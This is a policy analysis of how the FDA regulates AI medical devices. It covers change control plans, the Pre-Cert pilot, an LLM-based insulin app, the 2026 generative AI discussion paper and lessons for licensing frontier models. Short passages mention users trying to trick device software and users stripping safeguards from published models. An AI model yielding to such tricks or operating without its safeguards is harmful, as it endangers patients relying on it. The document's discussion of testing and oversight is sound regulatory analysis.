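Suppose the company also wants the software to find broken ribs. The company could use the same X-rays and much the same training method, but the plan would not cover the change. The company would need new reference diagnoses and a new pass mark for fractures because they are a different condition, so it would have to make a new submission.

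### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had plans for software updates. Radiology accounted for 15 of the plans (54%), neurology for four and anesthesiology for three. Radiology's share is much higher, at 76%, among all the devices on the FDA's AI list, but 28 plans are too few to conclude much.

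Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis also found that most manufacturers were not using PCCPs from 2023 to 2025. They called this a "missed opportunity," according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Part of the explanation is that companies had only draft guidance for most of that period. A plan also takes a lot of work before the product has earned anything, and when the final guidance came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray doubted whether that work would get updates out any faster. Companies had asked to add plans through the special 510(k), an abbreviated review for changes to a maker's own device, but the FDA refused. The counts may also understate interest, because a company that cannot agree with the FDA on a plan can withdraw it and still get the device authorized.

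These figures show that the FDA can review plans and that some companies want them, but not how many updates companies have made under the plans or whether patients benefited.

### The attempt to vet companies

While developing PCCPs, the FDA also tested a more ambitious way to handle updates in its Pre-Cert pilot, whose nine participants included Apple, Roche and Samsung. The agency would assess what the 2019 discussion paper called a developer's "culture of quality and organizational excellence," along with how the developer built, tested and monitored software. If the developer did well, its low-risk products might need no review, and it would share data on how its products performed in use.

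This would have suited software that changes every few weeks, since the FDA would not have needed to foresee each change. But the Act requires evidence about the device itself, and a maker's good record cannot replace it. The FDA had to run the pilot within its existing powers, mainly through the De Novo route, and found few suitable products. It also could not make participants hand over information that the law did not already require. Because of these limits, the FDA concluded in September 2022 that it needed a new law.

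Three months later Congress passed section 515C, which covers planned changes to a product but does not create a system for certifying developers. But the FDA must still refuse a plan in a PMA application if the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality rules, and it can refuse a plan for a 510(k) device if such failings could seriously endanger health. The main lesson of Pre-Cert for AI licensing is that if lawmakers want a regulator to vet developers as well as their products, they should write that power into the statute.

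### Changes that nobody listed

In the FDA's intensive care example, the company retrained its alarm to make it more sensitive. Sensitivity did not improve, but the company noticed that the new version could predict trouble 15 minutes before it began. The company had not listed prediction in its plan, and the agreed tests were not designed to measure it, so the FDA could require a new review. That is reasonable for a device with one job, because a new ability is likely to be close to the old one and the maker has a fair chance of noticing it.

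The developer of a general-purpose model has a much harder task. A version trained to write better code may also become better at breaking into computers, and a company can't set a pass mark for an ability it hasn't thought to test. Even within medicine, a PCCP helps only with changes that the maker can anticipate when it applies, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, a November 2026 paper on the European Union's proposal to adopt such plans.

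*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is not "blanket permission" for new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement." A new generation of a frontier model usually replaces the old model altogether. A regulator that copied the FDA's approach could approve narrow, testable updates in advance, but it would probably have to conduct a new review for each generation.

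## General-purpose models: what the FDA reviews and what falls outside

### UpDoc, a device with a language model

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, and described the app as the first software as a medical device to put patients in contact with a large language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots.

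Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin use by talking or typing to an agent, but fixed rules decide the dose. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a healthcare provider first chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the method of adjustment. The software then calculates each instruction from those settings. A single adjustment cannot exceed 20% unless the provider chooses another limit, according to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

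The FDA may already have cleared a device that uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), although MedTech Dive has reported that no device on the market uses it "in a regulated way." The FDA's two documents on UpDoc show that the agency cleared a product with a conversational agent, but neither mentions AI or a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* connects that agent to a patent in which a language model handles the dialogue and a separate algorithm handles the dose. If the company's description is accurate, the FDA has cleared at least one generative device. But that device is a dose calculator that patients can talk to, which is very different from a language model that decides how much insulin someone should take.

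The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad. UpDoc's maker ran no clinical tests. It submitted software and cybersecurity testing, and studies of whether patients and providers could use the product safely. That is reasonable evidence for a calculator whose rules a provider sets, but the conversation can introduce other errors. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the agent records 150, the calculator will apply its rule to the wrong number. The public documents give no error rate for the agent, although the full application may contain one.

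UpDoc also has a PCCP. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also has five. The company may adjust default settings, add new insulins, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, improve the interface and accept data from new sources. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. No category covers replacing the language model, so the company would have to determine whether that change needed a new submission.

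### The FDA's ideas for more capable devices

UpDoc's design meant the FDA did not have to judge a language model's medical decisions. On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking the public how it might review devices that rely on such decisions. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, as it was after the FDA's 2019 paper on software updates.

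The FDA would first rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to taking action with or without a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low for potential harm, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency room ranks high, though both are only information. A system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

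A maker could not move its product down the scale by adding a disclaimer. The FDA does not think "talk to your doctor" fixes an answer that otherwise tells the patient what to do. It would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general facts about diabetes and end by recommending a dose.

IDx-DR had one yes-or-no task, so its maker could test it by measuring two error rates. For generative devices that accept any question, the FDA writes, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical," as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency would instead borrow from medical training, where examiners test doctors on a range of skills rather than on every possible patient, and the doctors then practice under supervision. The FDA lists ten skills in four groups, and a company would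 test those relevant to its product.

| Group | Examples of what the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing an emergency; keeping to its role when a user tries to trick it; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowing current guidelines; asking useful follow-up questions; adjusting a dose for weight or kidney function |
| Generalizability | Giving consistent answers to reworded questions; performing equally well across dialects |
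| Agentic conduct (carrying out tasks in several steps) | Recognizing when a tool has failed; getting human approval before an irreversible step |

An exam is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. The questions may have been in the model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges, and the model may fail an easy case after passing a hard one. The agency therefore also wants clinical confirmation. A company could run the device on old patient records, run it in a working clinic with its answers hidden from staff, test it with actors trained to play patients, or have clinicians judge how it handles real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA says might not be necessary for every device.

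Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in this plan. Pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA does not explain how to write that specification for a device whose outputs vary.

Under this approach, a company tests the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone." ("Foundation model" is the FDA's term for a general-purpose model.) Each product built on a model would still need its own review, and passing would not show that the model is safe for other uses.

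### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the company monitors the device closely afterward. The company might repeat the original tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for declining performance.

A hypothetical symptom checker illustrates what testing before launch and review afterward can each catch. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. A test of 300 conversations before launch would have about a 74% chance of missing the problem. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. After launch, suppose the checker handles 100,000 conversations a month and clinicians review a random 1,000 of them. They would have a 63% chance of seeing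 at least one failure in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. By the end of the third month, about 300 patients would have received dangerous advice.

Innolitics supports the trade, arguing that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Innolitics is paid to advise device makers and proposed much the same idea to the FDA in 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument is still fair for rare errors with mild consequences, but much weaker for errors that kill. It also depends on reviewers recognizing a bad answer, a weakness it shares with recalls.

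In April 2026 the FDA refused to let Harrison.ai and other makers of radiology software replace premarket review with monitoring. The August idea is milder, since the agency would still review each device, but Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this sort of trade before and has been reluctant to make it in practice.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many device makers will rent a general-purpose model from another company. The supplier may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine, and the device could then behave differently than it did when it passed its tests. For example, the new version might refuse a question about overdoses that the old one answered, or format numbers in a way that the rest of the device misreads.

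A PCCP fits these updates poorly because the device maker cannot describe in advance a change that someone else will design. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's own files to authorization before the change takes effect. The maker could also repeat its original tests on the new version and compare the scores, but to do that in time, it has to know that the model has changed. Innolitics suggests nightly tests to catch unannounced changes, and a contract that requires notice and lets the maker stay on a fixed version until the supplier retires it.

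The FDA's other proposal is a voluntary, confidential file on the model, called a Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would send information directly to the FDA. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to it in their applications without seeing it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use.

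This is the paper's closest idea to a review of the model itself, and it is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Medical devices may be a small part of their business, and a developer that doesn't disclose it can still sell access to its model. A regulator that wanted the same information for a frontier license would probably have to require it.

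### Objections from industry, providers and lawyers

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over what the tests should measure. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but objects to testing for general "competency." It wants tests of the particular tasks a device will perform, because passing a competency test could suggest that the software has a doctor's general ability. This is a good objection to the name but a weaker one to the method, since the FDA would choose the tests based on the device's intended use.

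The Chamber also fears that the grid could become a new set of risk classes without a change in the law, and that a small difference in how a maker describes its product could greatly increase the evidence the maker needs. It asks the FDA not to assume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. The FDA worries that patients are less able than clinicians to notice a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that a tool that prepares a patient for an appointment is safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today, whoever uses it. The FDA could accommodate both points by asking who will check the answer before anyone acts on it.

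*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because developers are best placed to evaluate them. But developers cannot see everything that happens in a clinic, so some monitoring will need the hospital's cooperation.

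The FDA expressly left open whether it has the legal power to do any of this. Lenz thinks the proposals for review before sale fit existing law, while those for monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, so if the FDA examined a device as it would a doctor, it could be unclear which regulator was in charge. The Pre-Cert pilot failed partly because the FDA lacked the necessary powers, and a scheme that relied on monitoring could face the same problem.

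### What the FDA does not review

A person with diabetes can ask a general chatbot how much insulin to take, and the chatbot may answer. The FDA will generally not review the chatbot if its developer claims no medical use for it, because whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use. The agency can consider advertising and other evidence of the developer's intent, but a chatbot does not become a device just because people regularly ask it for medical advice. The discussion paper does not change this boundary, and Covington criticizes the paper for not explaining which generative functions are devices.

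In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, leaving some other tools outside review. Under the guidance on decision support software, which advises clinicians, the agency generally does not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the clinician can check the basis for the recommendation. Previously, a single recommendation usually made the software a device. The guidance on wellness products leaves more wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure outside review, as long as the maker does not sell them for diagnosing or treating disease.

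Both changes have a reasonable case. A doctor who can check a recommendation provides some protection, and reviewing every fitness tracker would take staff away from riskier products. But the protection is weaker if a busy doctor accepts the software's answer without checking, and a user may treat a wellness reading as a medical one. MedTech Dive also reports that the glucose sensor maker Dexcom sells a generative AI feature it has not submitted to the FDA, and that a pilot called TEMPO exempts some digital tools from premarket review.

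These exclusions depend on what the maker claims and where the product is used rather than on what the model can do. A company can therefore avoid review by claiming less for the same technology. A licensing law based on a model's capabilities would prevent this, but lawmakers could not copy the FDA's method for deciding what to review.

### Extending the method to frontier models

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in its 2023 report *Safe before Sale* that the model itself should need approval. Many products may depend on one model, so a flaw in it can spread to all of them, and the companies that build those products often cannot find the cause or fix it. The institute therefore wants the developer to prove that the model is safe, much as the maker of a high-risk device must.

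AI Now is an American research institute that favors strict rules for the AI industry. Its 2024 report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, found that the FDA's methods suit AI applications but may be unworkable for the base models behind them. A base model has no single stated use for which the FDA could weigh benefits against risks.

The August paper follows AI Now's division, since the FDA would test the application. But the proposed master file supports one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's points, that reviewers of an application need information only the model's developer has and currently have no reliable way to get it.

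Supporters of a gate have a good answer to the problem of unlisted uses. A regulator could test for a short list of severe dangers instead of deciding whether a model is good at everything. The list could include skill at cyberattacks, which the voluntary tests under the June 2026 order are meant to measure. AI Now's point still applies to everything left off the list. A model could pass such a gate and give terrible advice about insulin, so regulators of applications would still have a lot of work.

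Misuse is harder for the application-only approach to address. Device review mostly assumes that the user wants the product to work, though the FDA's proposed safety tests include attempts to trick the software. Someone planning a cyberattack can use a general chatbot or download a published model without using a regulated application. Requiring approval before release would at least let a regulator examine the model. But testing safeguards shows only how well they resist the attacks the testers tried. Once a developer has published a model, users can remove its safeguards, and the regulator cannot recall the copies.

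Neither requiring approval for release nor reviewing applications prevents harm that occurs before release. *Certified Safe* raises two such cases, theft of the model and dangerous use inside the company. The FDA has some power before sale, because a company generally needs its permission to begin a study on people if the device poses a significant risk to them. That power begins when a patient might be exposed to the device and does not cover building it in a laboratory. A rule requiring permission to train a model would therefore need a justification from outside device law.

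The deepest disagreement is over what to do without an agreed test of safety. One argument for requiring licenses is that companies will pay for better tests if they cannot sell without them. Drug law only partly supports this argument. When Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, researchers had been running randomized trials since the 1940s, so the law made companies use an existing method. For frontier models, a regulator would have to start with tests that might miss the worst dangers. It could refuse every model until the tests improved, or grant licenses on evidence it knew to be weak and risk giving the public false confidence.
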